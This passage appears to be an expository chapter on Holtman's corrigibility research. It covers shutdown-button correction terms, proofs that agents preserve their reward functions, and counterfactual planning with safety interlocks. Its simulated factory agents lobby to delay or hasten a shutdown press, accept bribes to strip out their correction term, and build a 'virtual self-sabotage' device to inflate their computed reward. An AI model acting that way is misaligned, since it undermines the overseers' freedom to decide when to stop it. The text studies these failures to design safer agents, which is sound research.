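The correction V_N(x) − V_S(x) depends only on x, so it is the same for every action the agent might take now and every state y that might follow. It therefore cannot change which action is best. The remaining terms are what an R_S agent maximises, so the corrected agent shuts down as an R_S agent would.

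Because the probabilities for each action add up to 1, the correction can also move outside the sum:

V(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x) + maxₐ Σᵧ p(x, a, y) · ( R_S(x, y) + γ V_S(y) )

The maximum on the right is V_S(x) by definition, so the two shutdown values cancel and V(x) = V_N(x). At the moment of the press, the agent acts like an R_S agent but has the same total value as an R_N agent. The rest of the proof depends on both of these facts.

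Finally, take a state x in which nobody has pressed the button. The reward for the coming step is R_N(x, y), so

V(x) = maxₐ Σᵧ p(x, a, y) · ( R_N(x, y) + γ V(y) )

This would be the equation of an R_N agent if V(y) were V_N(y). When people press the button during the step, the cancellation guarantees that V(y) = V_N(y). When they don't, y is another unpressed state, one step closer to the end of the run. At the end both values are zero, because there is nothing left to earn. We can therefore replace V(y) with V_N(y) in the last step, then in the step before it, and so on back to the first. At each step the corrected agent faces the same comparison as an R_N agent, so it chooses the same action.

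For example, if a factory runs for four steps and the press comes after the second, the backward calculation gives a correction term of 38 − 19 = 19.

| Start of step | Button | Value for the corrected agent | Value for an R_N agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | pressed earlier | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | just pressed | 10 + 19 + 0.9 × 10 = 38 | 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 |
| 2 | not pressed | 20 + 0.9 × 38 = 54.2 | 20 + 0.9 × 38 = 54.2 |
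| 1 | not pressed | 20 + 0.9 × 54.2 = 68.78 | 20 + 0.9 × 54.2 = 68.78 |

The values differ in step 4 because the agent has already received its compensation, so its only remaining utility comes from its electric cars. This difference does not affect the first two steps because the compensation in step 3 offsets it.

If the run has no last step, there is nowhere to begin working backwards. In his original proof, Holtman instead expands the equation forwards and stops each branch when it reaches a state in which somebody has just pressed the button, where he can substitute V_N. Branches without a press go on for ever. His follow-up paper treats this more carefully. He first proves the result for agents that stop after n steps, by showing that if it holds for n steps it also holds for n + 1, and then lets n grow without limit. (The proof there covers a more general device through which people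 can replace the agent's goal, and a button is the simplest case.)

The last move requires a discount factor γ below 1 and rewards that don't grow fast enough to cancel the discounting. The easiest way to meet the second condition is to require every reward to lie between −B and B, for some fixed B. The rewards after the first n steps are then worth at most γⁿB / (1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the factory that never closes, the rewards after the first 50 steps are worth about 1/200 of the total. Without discounting, both futures would be worth an infinite amount and the correction term would be infinity minus infinity.

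The argument doesn't depend on cars or on the particular rewards. It holds however the probabilities depend on the agent's lobbying, which explains why the simulated traces did not vary with lobbying power. The probabilities can even be wrong, as long as the agent uses the same ones to compute V, V_N and V_S. It then acts like an R_N agent with the same mistaken beliefs about the world. Holtman therefore extends the result to agents that learn, provided that their world models are consistent enough. But if the agent computes the correction term slightly wrongly, the cancellation is no longer exact.

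The result is also stronger than the theorem of Soares and colleagues. Their agent maximises expected normal utility conditional on nobody pressing the button, while Holtman's maximises the unconditional expectation.

Requirements 2 and 3, which forbid an incentive to prevent or cause a press, don't follow from the equality alone. The corrected agent has exactly as much reason to interfere with the button as an R_N agent, and R_N may itself give the agent reasons to interfere. Ryan Carey made a related point about a cruder form of indifference in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), where an agent avoids the button because its parts are slightly more useful elsewhere. Holtman therefore relies partly on the button's physical design to meet these two requirements.

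### A correct prediction with no weight

In the factory, knowing that a press is coming does not change an R_N agent's plans, because it will go on building petrol cars either way. The equality implies that the corrected agent plans in the same way until the press, even though its model contains the exact time it will happen.

This can be wasteful. In one simulation, Holtman gave the agent a single chance to stop production for a step and upgrade the petrol line from 10 cars a step to 20. He varied when this chance came. In the traces below, `I` is the step spent on the upgrade and `P` is a step with the upgraded line. The last column gives the extra reward from the upgrade before the press, discounted to the step spent on the upgrade. The agent always gives up a reward of 20 in that step, the value of the cars it doesn't build.

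| Upgrade available in step | Trace up to the press | Extra reward before the press |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `ppIPPP#` | 48.8 |
| 4 | `pppIPP#` | 34.2 |
| 5 | `ppppIP#` | 18 |
| 6 | `pppppI#` | 0 |

In step 6 the agent gives up ten cars for an upgrade that it never uses. It would turn down the offer in step 7, after people have pressed the button and it no longer values petrol cars.

The correction term makes upgrading in step 6 worth more to the agent than building cars. An improved line raises the value of a future without a press, in which the factory never closes, from 200 to 400, so the term rises from 100 to 300. Building ten cars in step 6 is worth 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200 to the agent, while upgrading is worth 0 + 0.9 × 400 = 360. Holtman describes V_N(x) as creating a virtual universe in which the agent gets to use its new line. The agent receives the reward it would have earned there,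 but the factory's owners get no cars from the upgrade.

The agent also neglects investments that would be useful after the press. In another set of runs, Holtman offered it an upgrade to the electric line in step 3. The agent refused when the improved line would build 15 or 20 electric cars a step and accepted when it would build 25 or more. Before the press, 20 electric cars are worth 20, no more than the ten petrol cars the agent can already build, so an R_N agent has no reason to pay for the upgrade. But people would press the button three steps later, and from then on the upgrade would have doubled the factory's reward. If the factory never closed, the extra cars would be worth about 66 at the time of the upgrade, against a cost of 20.

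Armstrong had accepted the same defect in his 2015 agent. Holtman lists it among the drawbacks of making an agent corrigible, since an agent without the correction plans more efficiently for a change it can foresee. In the follow-up paper, uncorrected agents bought a similar petrol upgrade only if they could at least recover its cost before their goal changed. An agent with a lobbying power of 0.2 bought it in steps 3 to 5 but not in step 6. But an agent that takes the coming press into account when it invests also has a reason to influence the press. With a lobbying power of 0.5, the agent bought the upgrade even in step 8 and then lobbied to keep using it.

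Holtman calls the corrected agent's attitude "bureaucratic blindness". He compares the agent to a well-run government agency that pays subsidies for solar panels under the current rules until the day the policy changes. The civil servants may know that the change is coming, and even that the subsidies have failed, but they ignore this when they process an application. He also mentions companies in which a project team lists cancellation as a risk and then declares it out of scope. A team that plans as if its budget and goals were fixed will not spend any resources on lobbying management to keep the project alive. Holtman sees this blindness as a way of keeping the managers in control. The comparison makes the agent's behaviour seem less strange, although a human manager could still stop an obviously pointless purchase on the last day.

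### Why "it believes the button will never be pressed" is inexact

The agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the button press, and in some unusual cases that prediction affects what the agent does. Holtman therefore warns that it is not completely accurate to say the agent believes nobody will ever press the button. He says more carefully that the agent decides on the counterfactual assumption that the button will never be pressed, but adds that this doesn't cover every case either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's term "effective disbelief" has the advantage of describing how an agent behaves without specifying what its model contains.

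The difference matters because a false belief would spread to other predictions, as in the example of the frightened user. Holtman's agent expects both the setback and the press, and the correction term makes the futures with and without the press equal in value.

The agent can also have a reason to prepare for the press. Suppose that pressing the button sets off an alarm that halts the whole assembly line for one step, and that the agent can disconnect the alarm beforehand by building one car fewer. An agent that believed the button would never be pressed would have no reason to do this. But an R_N agent knows that the press will come and that the alarm would make it lose a step of petrol production. In the factory that never closes, its future at the moment of the press is worth 180 with the alarm connected and 200 with it disconnected. One step earlier, leaving the alarm connected is therefore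 worth 20 + 0.9 × 180 = 182, and disconnecting it is worth 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198. The R_N agent disconnects the alarm, and so does the corrected agent. The correction makes the agent indifferent to the change of goal, but not to any other effect of the press on petrol production.

In another case, Holtman let the agent change its reward function. An action available in step 3 would rewrite R_S so that petrol cars earned 2 after the press instead of −2. The agent could take this action and still build its usual ten cars in the same step. If it believed that nobody would press the button, it would have no reason to care what R_S contained. But in the simulation it refused the edit, and Holtman proves that it has an incentive to protect R_S as long as there is any chance of a press.

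## Proofs that the agent preserves its reward function

The full reward function R contains the normal goal, the shutdown goal and the correction term. The equality with R_N and R_S agents applies to an agent that has R, so it no longer predicts the agent's behaviour if the agent replaces R. The refused edit to R_S suggests that the agent keeps R of its own accord. Proving this requires a model in which an agent can lose its reward function, which the equation for V used so far does not allow.

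### A reward function that can change

In that equation, the state of the world changes from step to step while R stays fixed, as part of the agent's definition. Holtman calls such a function "Platonic". An agent of any intelligence uses no resources to protect a Platonic reward function, because its model contains no event that could damage the function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that in a real machine, a physical system computes the rewards, and that system is part of the world the agent can alter.

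Holtman therefore divides each state into two parts and writes it as rx. The r is the reward function stored in the agent, and x is everything else in the world. An action can change both parts, so the next state, sy, may contain a different function s. One equation picks the agent's action:

π(rx) = the action a with the highest Σₛᵧ p(rx, a, sy) · ( r(rx, sy) + γ V(r, sy) )

A second equation gives the value, which now depends on two reward functions:

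V(c, rx) = Σₛᵧ p(rx, π(rx), sy) · ( c(rx, sy) + γ V(c, sy) )

Here r determines the agent's actions, through π(rx), and c determines how many points those actions earn. When an agent considers changing its reward function from r to s, it predicts what an agent with s would do and scores the results with r, no matter how far ahead it looks.

Suppose an R_S agent runs the factory that never closes and could turn itself into an R_N agent. The R_N agent would build petrol cars and rate its own future at 200. But R_S assigns −20 to each step of petrol production, so V(R_S, R_N x) = −200, while V(R_S, R_S x) = 100. The R_S agent therefore keeps its reward function.

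Only the reward function is now part of the modelled world. The discount factor and the planning machinery are still Platonic, so the model cannot represent damage to them. In his follow-up paper, Holtman calls this an obvious gap between the model and reality, since a real computer can break, lose power or be taken over by an attacker.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt and colleagues had already compared several ways for an agent to value a future in which its goal might change. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

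A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the function it will hold at that step. It types the command, because every later step then scores 1 and the total reaches 1 / (1 − γ), the most any agent can get. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. The command doesn't change its calculation, so it may or may not type it, and for the same reason it may damage its own circuits. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but it predicts how it would act after the edit. It would play worse chess if it scored every position 1, so it doesn't type the command.

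Holtman's two equations describe a realistic agent. For such agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is optimal under the initial utility function, every policy the agent later adopts also acts optimally under that function. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a policy that takes a worse action after some observation. Every observation has a non-zero probability in the model, so the new policy would have a strictly lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent would not choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, while the newer theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

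The theorem allows harmless edits, such as adopting a policy that would act badly only in situations the agent will never reach. It has limits that matter for a shutdown button. It covers the agent's edits to itself, but not edits by its designers. It assumes that the world responds to the agent's other actions the same way whether or not the agent has edited itself. It concerns only the utility function, so the chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins.

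Many learning systems are not realistic agents in this sense. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that model-free agents, which learn what actions lead to reward without predicting future states, don't evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Off-policy learners such as Q-learning, which learn the value of one policy while following another, don't predict how an edit would change their later behaviour.

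An ordinary agent's tendency to preserve its goal is part of the shutdown problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which a realistic agent avoids the user and the stored parameters of its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks. Holtman's design uses this tendency to support shutdown by including the shutdown rule in the agent's reward function, so an agent that protects the function also protects the rule.

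### How far the 2015 failure came from the model

Soares and colleagues concluded that their agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour as it acquired hardware, started new processes or "rewrote its own source code". Holtman replies that part of this conclusion comes from using a Platonic model.

The 2015 equations support him on source code. In them, the agent's second action always maximises U, and U is the same function whatever the agent did first, so no first action can give the agent a different goal. The model therefore cannot represent an agent that loses its shutdown goal or one that protects it. The remark about source code extends the theorem to a case that the equations don't cover.

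The heavy machinery on the building site, by contrast, consists of separate machines that belong to the world in both models. Holtman's corrected agent is just as indifferent to whether such machines will stop, unless he adds a penalty to R_N. His reply therefore applies to successors but not to sub-agents. Even for successors, the repair depends both on moving the reward function into the world and on how he calculates the correction term, as the proof for R_S shows.

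### Three conditions

Once the reward function can change, the equivalence proof needs three conditions. In words, they are:

- **C1:** The action the agent chooses never leads to a change in its stored reward function.
- **C2:** The reward for an event doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has stored.
- **C3:** The world responds to an action in the same way whichever of the three functions R, R_N and R_S the agent has stored.

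In symbols, C1 requires that for every x, and for r equal to R, R_N or R_S,

if p(rx, π(rx), sy) > 0, then s = r

For C2, let F, r₁ and r₂ each be any of the three functions. Then

F(r₁x, r₁y) = F(r₂x, r₂y)

C3 requires that, for every x, y and a,

p(rx, a, ry) has the same value for r = R, r = R_N and r = R_S

The sum over sy includes every reward function s that the agent might hold next, but under C1 the chosen action gives all of them except r a probability of zero. The sum then runs over y alone, as it did when the reward function was Platonic. The rest of the proof replaces the rewards and probabilities of an R agent with those of an R_N or R_S agent, which are equal to them by C2 and C3.

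C2 is easy to satisfy, and all the reward functions in Holtman's paper do so. For example, ten petrol cars earn 20 under R_N whatever the agent has in its memory. C3 fails if a person or a device can read the agent's stored function and treat the agent differently because of it. Holtman thinks no physical system could satisfy C3 perfectly, but a real one could come close enough that the difference has no practical effect.

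C1 is the most demanding of the three, and the equivalence proof assumes it. The proof shows that an agent will behave as intended if it keeps its reward function, but gives no reason to think it will keep it. C1 requires the agent to leave the function unchanged and to choose an action that stops everything else in the world from changing it.

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues gives C1 some support by showing that a realistic agent won't make a harmful edit to itself in a world that doesn't reward the edit. Holtman closes a small remaining gap by making his agent break ties in favour of actions that leave the reward function untouched. Neither helps when somebody else can make the edit or reward the agent for making it. Holtman considers some version of C1 unavoidable and says that whether it holds in practice will depend partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the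 society around it.

It will also depend on how well the agent plans. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may choose an action slightly worse than the best one, by at most an amount ε. Each step earns between 0 and 1. They found that after t steps of possible self-modification, the value such an agent stands to lose can be as high as

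ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to a limit of 1 / (1 − γ), which is everything there is to earn. The loss grows because of discounting. An edit that does its damage far in the future costs almost nothing by today's reckoning, so it falls within the permitted error, but the damage is full-sized when it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the possible loss reaches the limit of 10 by step 67.

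This is a worst case, and most such agents might do much better. Tětek and colleagues also found that the loss does not grow over time for an agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor, because such an agent has no reason to make edits it considers harmful. Their model contains no shutdown button or other means of correction, so it doesn't describe Holtman's agent directly. But it does show that a theorem about perfect planners may not support C1 for nearly perfect ones.

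### Why the agent protects R_S

Holtman proves that the corrected agent prefers to keep R_S as it is. This is surprising at first, because before the press the agent acts exactly like an R_N agent, and an R_N agent is indifferent to what R_S contains.

Let R_S′ be an altered version of R_S, and let R′ be the full reward function that contains it. The agent can either make this edit or take an action that is identical in every other respect and leaves R alone. Now consider a state x in which somebody has just pressed the button. If the agent made the edit, a successor with R′ is in charge, and it acts on R_S′ from now on. The original agent scores the successor's actions with its own R:

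V(R, R′x) = V(R_S, R_S′x) + V_N(x) − V_S(x)

If the agent didn't make the edit, the value is

V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + V_N(x) − V_S(x)

The original agent calculates the correction V_N(x) − V_S(x) with its own unaltered R, so the correction is the same in both lines and only the first term differs. An R_S agent does as well as possible by R_S, so an agent with a different goal can at best equal it. If R_S′ leads to actions that score lower under R_S, the first line is smaller than the second, and the agent, which works this out in advance, refuses the edit.

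In the factory that never closes, suppose the edit changes the reward for a petrol car built after the press from −2 to 2. The successor then keeps building petrol cars after the press. The original R_S gives −20 for each step in which it does so, or −200 in total.

| Shutdown goal after the press | Future scored by the original R_S | Correction | Total at the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| original R_S | 100 | 200 − 100 = 100 | 200 |
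| altered R_S′ | −200 | 200 − 100 = 100 | −100 |

The edit lowers the value at the press by 300.

The correction doesn't make up for this loss because V_S(x) is the value for an imaginary agent that still has the original R_S, which is 100 whatever the real agent has done to its memory. Using the imaginary agent's value is the second half of Holtman's repair. The 2015 compensation instead subtracts what the agent would actually get from its shutdown goal after a press. If we extend it in the most direct way to an agent that can edit itself, the compensation after this edit would be 200 − (−200) = 400, and the total would be −200 + 400 = 200. The agent would be indifferent to the edit, even with its reward function inside the world.

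It works only for damage to the reward function. The agent still loses nothing by sabotaging the electric car line, because the sabotage also lowers V_S(x).

Besides C1 to C3, the proof for R_S has three premises:

- There is a non-zero chance that people will press the button. Otherwise the agent never reaches a state in which R_S matters.
- The altered function is *materially different*, which means that it leads the successor to take actions that are no longer the best by the original function.
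- The successor is itself corrigible, so that C1 to C3 hold for it too. Without this premise, nobody could say that it will act like an R_N agent before the press and follow R_S′ afterwards.

The first premise is enough to give the agent a preference, but possibly a very weak one. If the press is certain to come at the end of step 6, the agent loses 300 × 0.9⁴, or about 197, by accepting an edit offered in step 3. If the chance of a press is one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 0.2. An agent that expected the button to stay up would therefore give up its shutdown goal for a single petrol car, which is worth 2. The incentive would give the least protection to people who almost never use the button.

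### Rewrites that the agent accepts

Holtman tested the incentive by letting the agent rewrite a number in its reward function in step 3 and still build its usual ten cars.

| Number the agent can rewrite | Indifferent at | Refuses at |
|---|---|---|
| reward for an electric car in R_N (originally 1) | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 |
| reward for a petrol car in R_S (originally −2) | 0.5 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 |

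If an electric car earns 1.5 before the press, it is still worth less than a petrol car, so the successor would build petrol cars despite the edit. At 2.0 the two are worth the same to the successor, which might build either. The simulator resolves such ties in the worst way for the agent, so the agent refuses the edit. It also refuses if a petrol car earns 1.0 after the press, as much as an electric one. At 0.5 the successor still builds electric cars, so the agent is indifferent to the edit, even though it changes a penalty into a reward.

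Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the agent expects to happen later. Suppose that, before anyone presses the button, the electric line will improve to 15 cars a step. With the reward at 1.5 per electric car, the successor would earn 22.5 from these cars, compared with 20 from ten petrol cars, so it would switch to electric. Under the original R_N, those 15 cars are worth only 15, so an agent that foresaw the improvement would refuse the edit. An agent that didn't foresee it would see no harm in the edit.

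Everitt and colleagues see a reason not to punish every edit. Some edits are useful, such as those that make the agent compute faster without changing what it does, and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful ones.

### The Weasel and the Cat

C1 fails in what Holtman calls hostile universes, which he illustrates with two invented animals. One, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. By definition the agent cannot stop it, so no agent in that universe can be corrigible.

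The Bribal Cat is subtler. Just before step 3, it offers the agent free petrol cars for removing the correction term from its reward function. Holtman tried bribes in steps of two cars, with the lobbying power at 0.6. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. Its successor, which no longer had a correction term, then lobbied to delay the button press.

The original agent is indifferent to the timing of the press, so the successor does harm only by wasting cars on lobbying. The successor can delay the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 11 by giving up one car in each step from 4 to 10. Discounted to step 3, those seven cars are worth about 9.4. Four free cars are worth 8, which is too little to make up for the loss, but six are worth 12, which is enough.

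This doesn't contradict the proof for R_S. The proof compares an edit with an action that is otherwise identical, and a bribe makes the two unequal. It also requires a corrigible successor, and an agent without the correction term is not corrigible. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the world doesn't respond to edits. But it is worrying that the agent accepts less than one step's production in exchange for giving up the whole mechanism that keeps it from lobbying. It does so because it values only cars, not people's freedom to decide when to press the button.

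Holtman changed the reward function so that the agent loses 10,000 points in any step in which its stored function changes. The agent then refused 5,004 cars in exchange for such a change but accepted 5,006. Since 10,000 points are worth exactly 5,000 petrol cars, the penalty's only effect was to increase the number of cars the agent required by 5,000.

A larger penalty would make the agent even harder to bribe, but Holtman warns that the agent would also divert a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against remote dangers such as giant meteorites, and would be easier to blackmail. Suppose an attacker threatens to alter the function unless the agent hands over two cars, worth 4 points in total. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the agent does better by giving in if the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being real.

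In his follow-up paper, Holtman applies the same reasoning to a penalty for entering a safety zone around the agent's computer. He caps the reward for car production at twice the rate that people expect the agent to achieve, then makes the penalty just large enough to cancel the most the agent could gain by tampering. He argues that an arbitrarily large penalty might lead the agent to endanger people who never meant to attack the computer.

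### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman found the problem with C3 while writing the equivalence proof. He couldn't complete the proof without assuming that the world treats the three agents alike, so he asked whether an agent could gain by making that assumption false, and found that it could.

The agent builds a device that reads the reward function stored in the agent's computer and sabotages electric car production if that function is R_S. The sabotage never happens in the real world, because the agent has R stored both before and after the button press. But to calculate V_S(x), the agent models a world in which it has R_S stored, and in that world the device sabotages production.

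Suppose the device would halve electric car production in the factory that never closes. V_S(x) falls from 100 to 50, while the real agent goes on building ten electric cars a step. The value at the press is now

100 + 200 − 50 = 250

instead of 200. The device never touches the real line, so no real loss cancels the gain, and the agent keeps the extra 50. Holtman calls this *virtual self-sabotage*.

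The extra reward also gives the agent a reason to bring the press forward. One step before the press, its future is worth 20 + 0.9 × 250 = 245, compared with 250 if the press comes now. The agent therefore gains about 5 by bringing the press forward one step, and loses only 2 by giving up a car to lobby. In Holtman's simulation, the agent could build the device in step 3 by stopping production for that step, an action marked `S` in the traces.

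| Lobbying power | Action trace up to the press | The press comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | `ppS<<#` | after step 5 |
| 0.7 | `<<S<#` | after step 4 |
| 0.8 | `<<S<#` | after step 4 |
| 1.0 | `p<S<#` | after step 4 |
| 1.5 | `<<S#` | after step 3 |

The agent built the device every time and lobbied for an earlier press, in most cases even before it had built the device.

One defence is to make the device impossible to build. After the press, R and R_S agents behave identically, so the device would have to detect the stored function itself. Holtman suggests shielding the computer, surrounding it with noise generators and penalising the agent for anything that enters the area. He is not satisfied with this solution, because an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might believe that an impossible detector would work, and the device only has to work in the agent's own calculation.

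His better solution is to change what the agent imagines. In the revised correction term, the imaginary agents have R stored, just like the real one, but they replace it whenever they use it. One reads R as R_N and the other reads it as R_S. Holtman writes these substitutions as TN and TS, so the term becomes

f(Rx) = V^TN(R_N, Rx) − V^TS(R_S, Rx)

The device now finds R in the real world and in both imaginary ones, so it never goes off. V_S stays at 100, the value at the press stays at 200, and the agent would lose a step of production by building the device.

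The new term also simplifies the proof. Every reward and probability in the proof now refers to an agent that has R stored, so one agent's rewards and probabilities no longer have to be replaced with another's, and C2 and C3 are unnecessary. The proof still needs a version of C1, which requires that neither the real agent nor either of the imaginary ones chooses an action that changes the stored R. But the result is harder to interpret. The earlier proof compared the corrected agent with ordinary R_N and R_S agents, while the new one shows that it acts like an agent that has R stored and reads it as R_N or R_S.

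### When the agent loses its reward function anyway

The revised agent can still fall victim to the Weasel or take the Cat's bribe. Its behaviour then depends partly on what it does before the change, while R is still in place. Holtman expects that an agent will call for help if it foresees an attack and calling makes the attack less likely to succeed. He thinks designers could also add an explicit reward for raising an alarm.

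An agent that expects to lose its reward function can also prepare for its successor. With a bribe of six cars and a lobbying power of 1.5, the simulated agent lobbied for an earlier button press in steps 1 and 2 and accepted the bribe in step 3. The button was pressed at the end of that step, before the successor could waste any cars on delaying it. Holtman finds it very encouraging that the agent tries to limit the damage by the standards of its original reward function. But that damage is measured in cars, and the agent limited it here by interfering with the people's decision, which the correction term was supposed to prevent. Holtman asks whether a clever attacker could exploit this tendency, and whether penalties could block such attacks.

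There is no proof about how the agent behaves in these cases. The existing proofs show that two agents take exactly the same action in every state, which can't be true if one of them may lose its reward function. Holtman suggests trying to prove something weaker, such as that the two agents act alike until one fails to protect its reward function. After what he calls a shallow literature search, he concluded that how to reason formally about such weaker equivalences was still an open question.

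## Planning in a world where the stop button has no effect

Holtman's 2019 agent plans in an accurate model of the world and needs an exactly calculated correction term to make it indifferent to whether its stop button is pressed. An agent can do without the correction term if the model it plans in leaves out the button's effect on it. Holtman calls this *counterfactual planning*. He came to it while trying to draw the correction-term agents as diagrams, which was much harder than he had expected. After trying and dropping several notations, he succeeded by giving up the correction term and drawing each agent with two diagrams instead of one.

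One diagram shows the *learning world*, where the agent acts and collects observations. The other shows the *planning world*, a model inside the agent's computer in which it works out what to do. In every step the agent

1. adds its latest observation to its records and updates what it has learned from them,
2. builds a new planning world that starts from the present state,
3. finds the policy with the highest expected utility in that planning world, and
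4. performs that policy's action for the present state in the real world.

Each record contains a state, the action the agent took in it and the state that followed. A learning system uses these records to produce a function L, which approximates the real probabilities p(x, a, y). Holtman doesn't specify how the learning system works. He asks only that L should become a good enough approximation, by whatever test suits the application. The test measures how well L predicts the agent's surroundings, not how much reward the agent earns.

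An ordinary planner makes its planning world as accurate as it can, whereas a counterfactual planner deliberately makes its planning world inaccurate in at least one way. In Holtman's simplest example, the planning world ends after N steps, although the real agent will run forever. Suppose the agent manages the factory that never closes and can skip one step of production, worth 20, to double its petrol line. With N = 2, building cars is worth 20 + 18 = 38 and upgrading is worth 0 + 36 = 36, so the agent builds cars. With N = 3, the totals are 54.2 and 68.4, so it upgrades. The two-step agent may have information that its factory will still be there next year, but it doesn't use that information in planning.

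### Reading the diagrams

A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for something one could observe, such as the state of the factory in step 3, and an arrow points from one node to another that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop. A formula above each node gives its value, or the probabilities of its possible values, in terms of the nodes that point to it. The diagram can therefore serve as instructions for a simulator, which follows the arrows and fills in one node after another, much as a spreadsheet does.

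The policy chooses actions at the square *decision nodes*, and the diamond-shaped *utility nodes* hold the rewards. A diagram's expected utility is the discounted sum of its utility nodes, averaged over many runs of the simulator with the best policy in the decision nodes.

In the basic planning world, each state has an arrow to the decision taken in it, and both have arrows to the next state. Each diamond represents the score for a move from one state to the next.

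### An agent with three interlocks

A *safety interlock* is a mechanism that stops a machine under a specified condition. Holtman gives his agent three of them by adding one more item to the learning world, a *mode* that is either "go" or "stop". The mode switches to "stop" if any of these conditions holds:

| Interlock | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| stop button | the button is down | people can halt the agent when they see it misbehave |
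| time limit | the agent has run for more than T_max steps | the agent stops even if the people overseeing it no longer can |
| power ceiling | the expected utility of the planning world exceeds U_max | the agent stops if its power grows too fast for people to react |

Once the mode changes to "stop", it never changes back. In "go" mode the agent performs the action it computes using the planning world. In "stop" mode it does nothing, although a designer could have it run a prepared shutdown routine instead.

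The power ceiling is set on expected utility, which the agent computes anyway. Following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Holtman treats the ability to achieve goals as a measure of power, whatever its source, including intelligence or money. In the factory that never closes, expected utility is 200. Suppose the ceiling, U_max, is 300, and the agent discovers how to double its petrol line by giving up one step's production. Its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 400 = 360, and the interlock trips before the new line exists. The interlock would trip as readily for a harmless improvement like this one as for a dangerous one, so a great deal depends on who chooses U_max and how.

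The planning world has no mode and no interlocks. If people press the stop button there, the button goes down but the agent carries on. The agent also has no motive to keep its expected utility under the ceiling, because exceeding it has no effect there.

Holtman reuses the basic planning diagram for this agent. The diagram is meant to forecast the real future of an agent without interlocks, so it becomes counterfactual once the real agent has them.

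### One press in both worlds

Suppose the stop button will be pressed at the end of step 3, and the agent has learned enough about its owners to predict this. The last column shows the plan the agent makes in step 1.

| Step | Button | Learning world | Planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | "go", builds ten petrol cars | builds ten petrol cars |
| 2 | up | "go", builds ten petrol cars | builds ten petrol cars |
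| 3 | up, pressed at the end | "go", builds ten petrol cars | builds ten petrol cars |
| 4 | down | "stop", does nothing | builds ten petrol cars |
| 5 | down | "stop", does nothing | builds ten petrol cars |

The forecast of the button is right in every row. The forecast of the agent's own behaviour is wrong from step 4 onwards.

Suppose the agent can lobby in step 3, giving up one car to delay the button press by a step. An accurate planner would expect 20 if it built ten cars and then stopped, and 18 + 0.9 × 20 = 36 if it lobbied once and stopped a step later. If it lobbied in every step, it would never stop and would expect 180. The interlock agent, like the corrected agent, expects 200 if it builds ten cars and 198 if it lobbies, so it builds the ten cars and people switch it off.

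Holtman later described his 2019 agents as utility maximisers in a pretend world, which helps explain why the interlock agent resembles them. Like them, it ignores a coming press of the stop button when it plans. But it doesn't calculate a shutdown value, V_S, so it can't lower V_S through virtual self-sabotage.

### Indifference and the path to value

The 2019 proof needed a page of algebra to show that the agent gains nothing by controlling the button. The arrows in a diagram can sometimes show the same thing.

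Holtman first defines indifference for a node X in a planning world. The agent is indifferent to X if the diagram's expected utility stays the same whatever formula replaces the one above X.

Nobody can try every replacement, so Holtman adds a graphical test. A node is *on a path to value* if the arrows lead from a decision node, through that node, to a utility node. If the agent's decisions can affect a node that is not on a path to value, the agent is indifferent to that node. Holtman calls this almost a tautology, because the simulator never uses such a node's value to compute the agent's reward.

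A small example has one decision and two rewards. In this step the agent either builds ten cars or builds nine and lobbies. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the step, and with lobbying they don't. In the next step the factory earns 20 if it is running. The diagram has these arrows:

- from the decision to this step's reward
- from the decision to the button
- from the button to next step's production
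- from next step's production to next step's reward

In the first version of the diagram, the decision can affect the next step's reward through the button. The second version removes the arrow from the button to production, so the factory runs in the next step whether or not the button is pressed. The decision still affects the button, but the button no longer affects the reward.

| What the button does | Expected utility with the arrow | Expected utility without it |
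|---|---|---|
| goes down unless the agent lobbies | 36 (the agent lobbies) | 38 |
| always stays up | 38 | 38 |
| always goes down | 20 | 38 |

Without the arrow, expected utility no longer depends on how the button behaves. In every row, it is 38 and the agent builds ten cars.

The intervention that would have repaired the 2015 compensation cuts the arrows leading into the button. Holtman leaves those arrows alone and cuts an arrow leading out, so the button in the planning world still goes down when people press it. (He has also changed his mind about what went wrong in 2015. He now attributes the failure to the use of a conditional probability where the calculation called for a counterfactual, and says that the fixed reward function didn't matter much.)

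Any agent that passes the test is indifferent, but an indifferent agent can still fail it, as the corrected agent of 2019 does. Its button is on a path to value because a press changes every later reward, and the agent is indifferent only because those changes add up to zero. Its diagram has no missing arrow, which may be why Holtman had such trouble drawing it.

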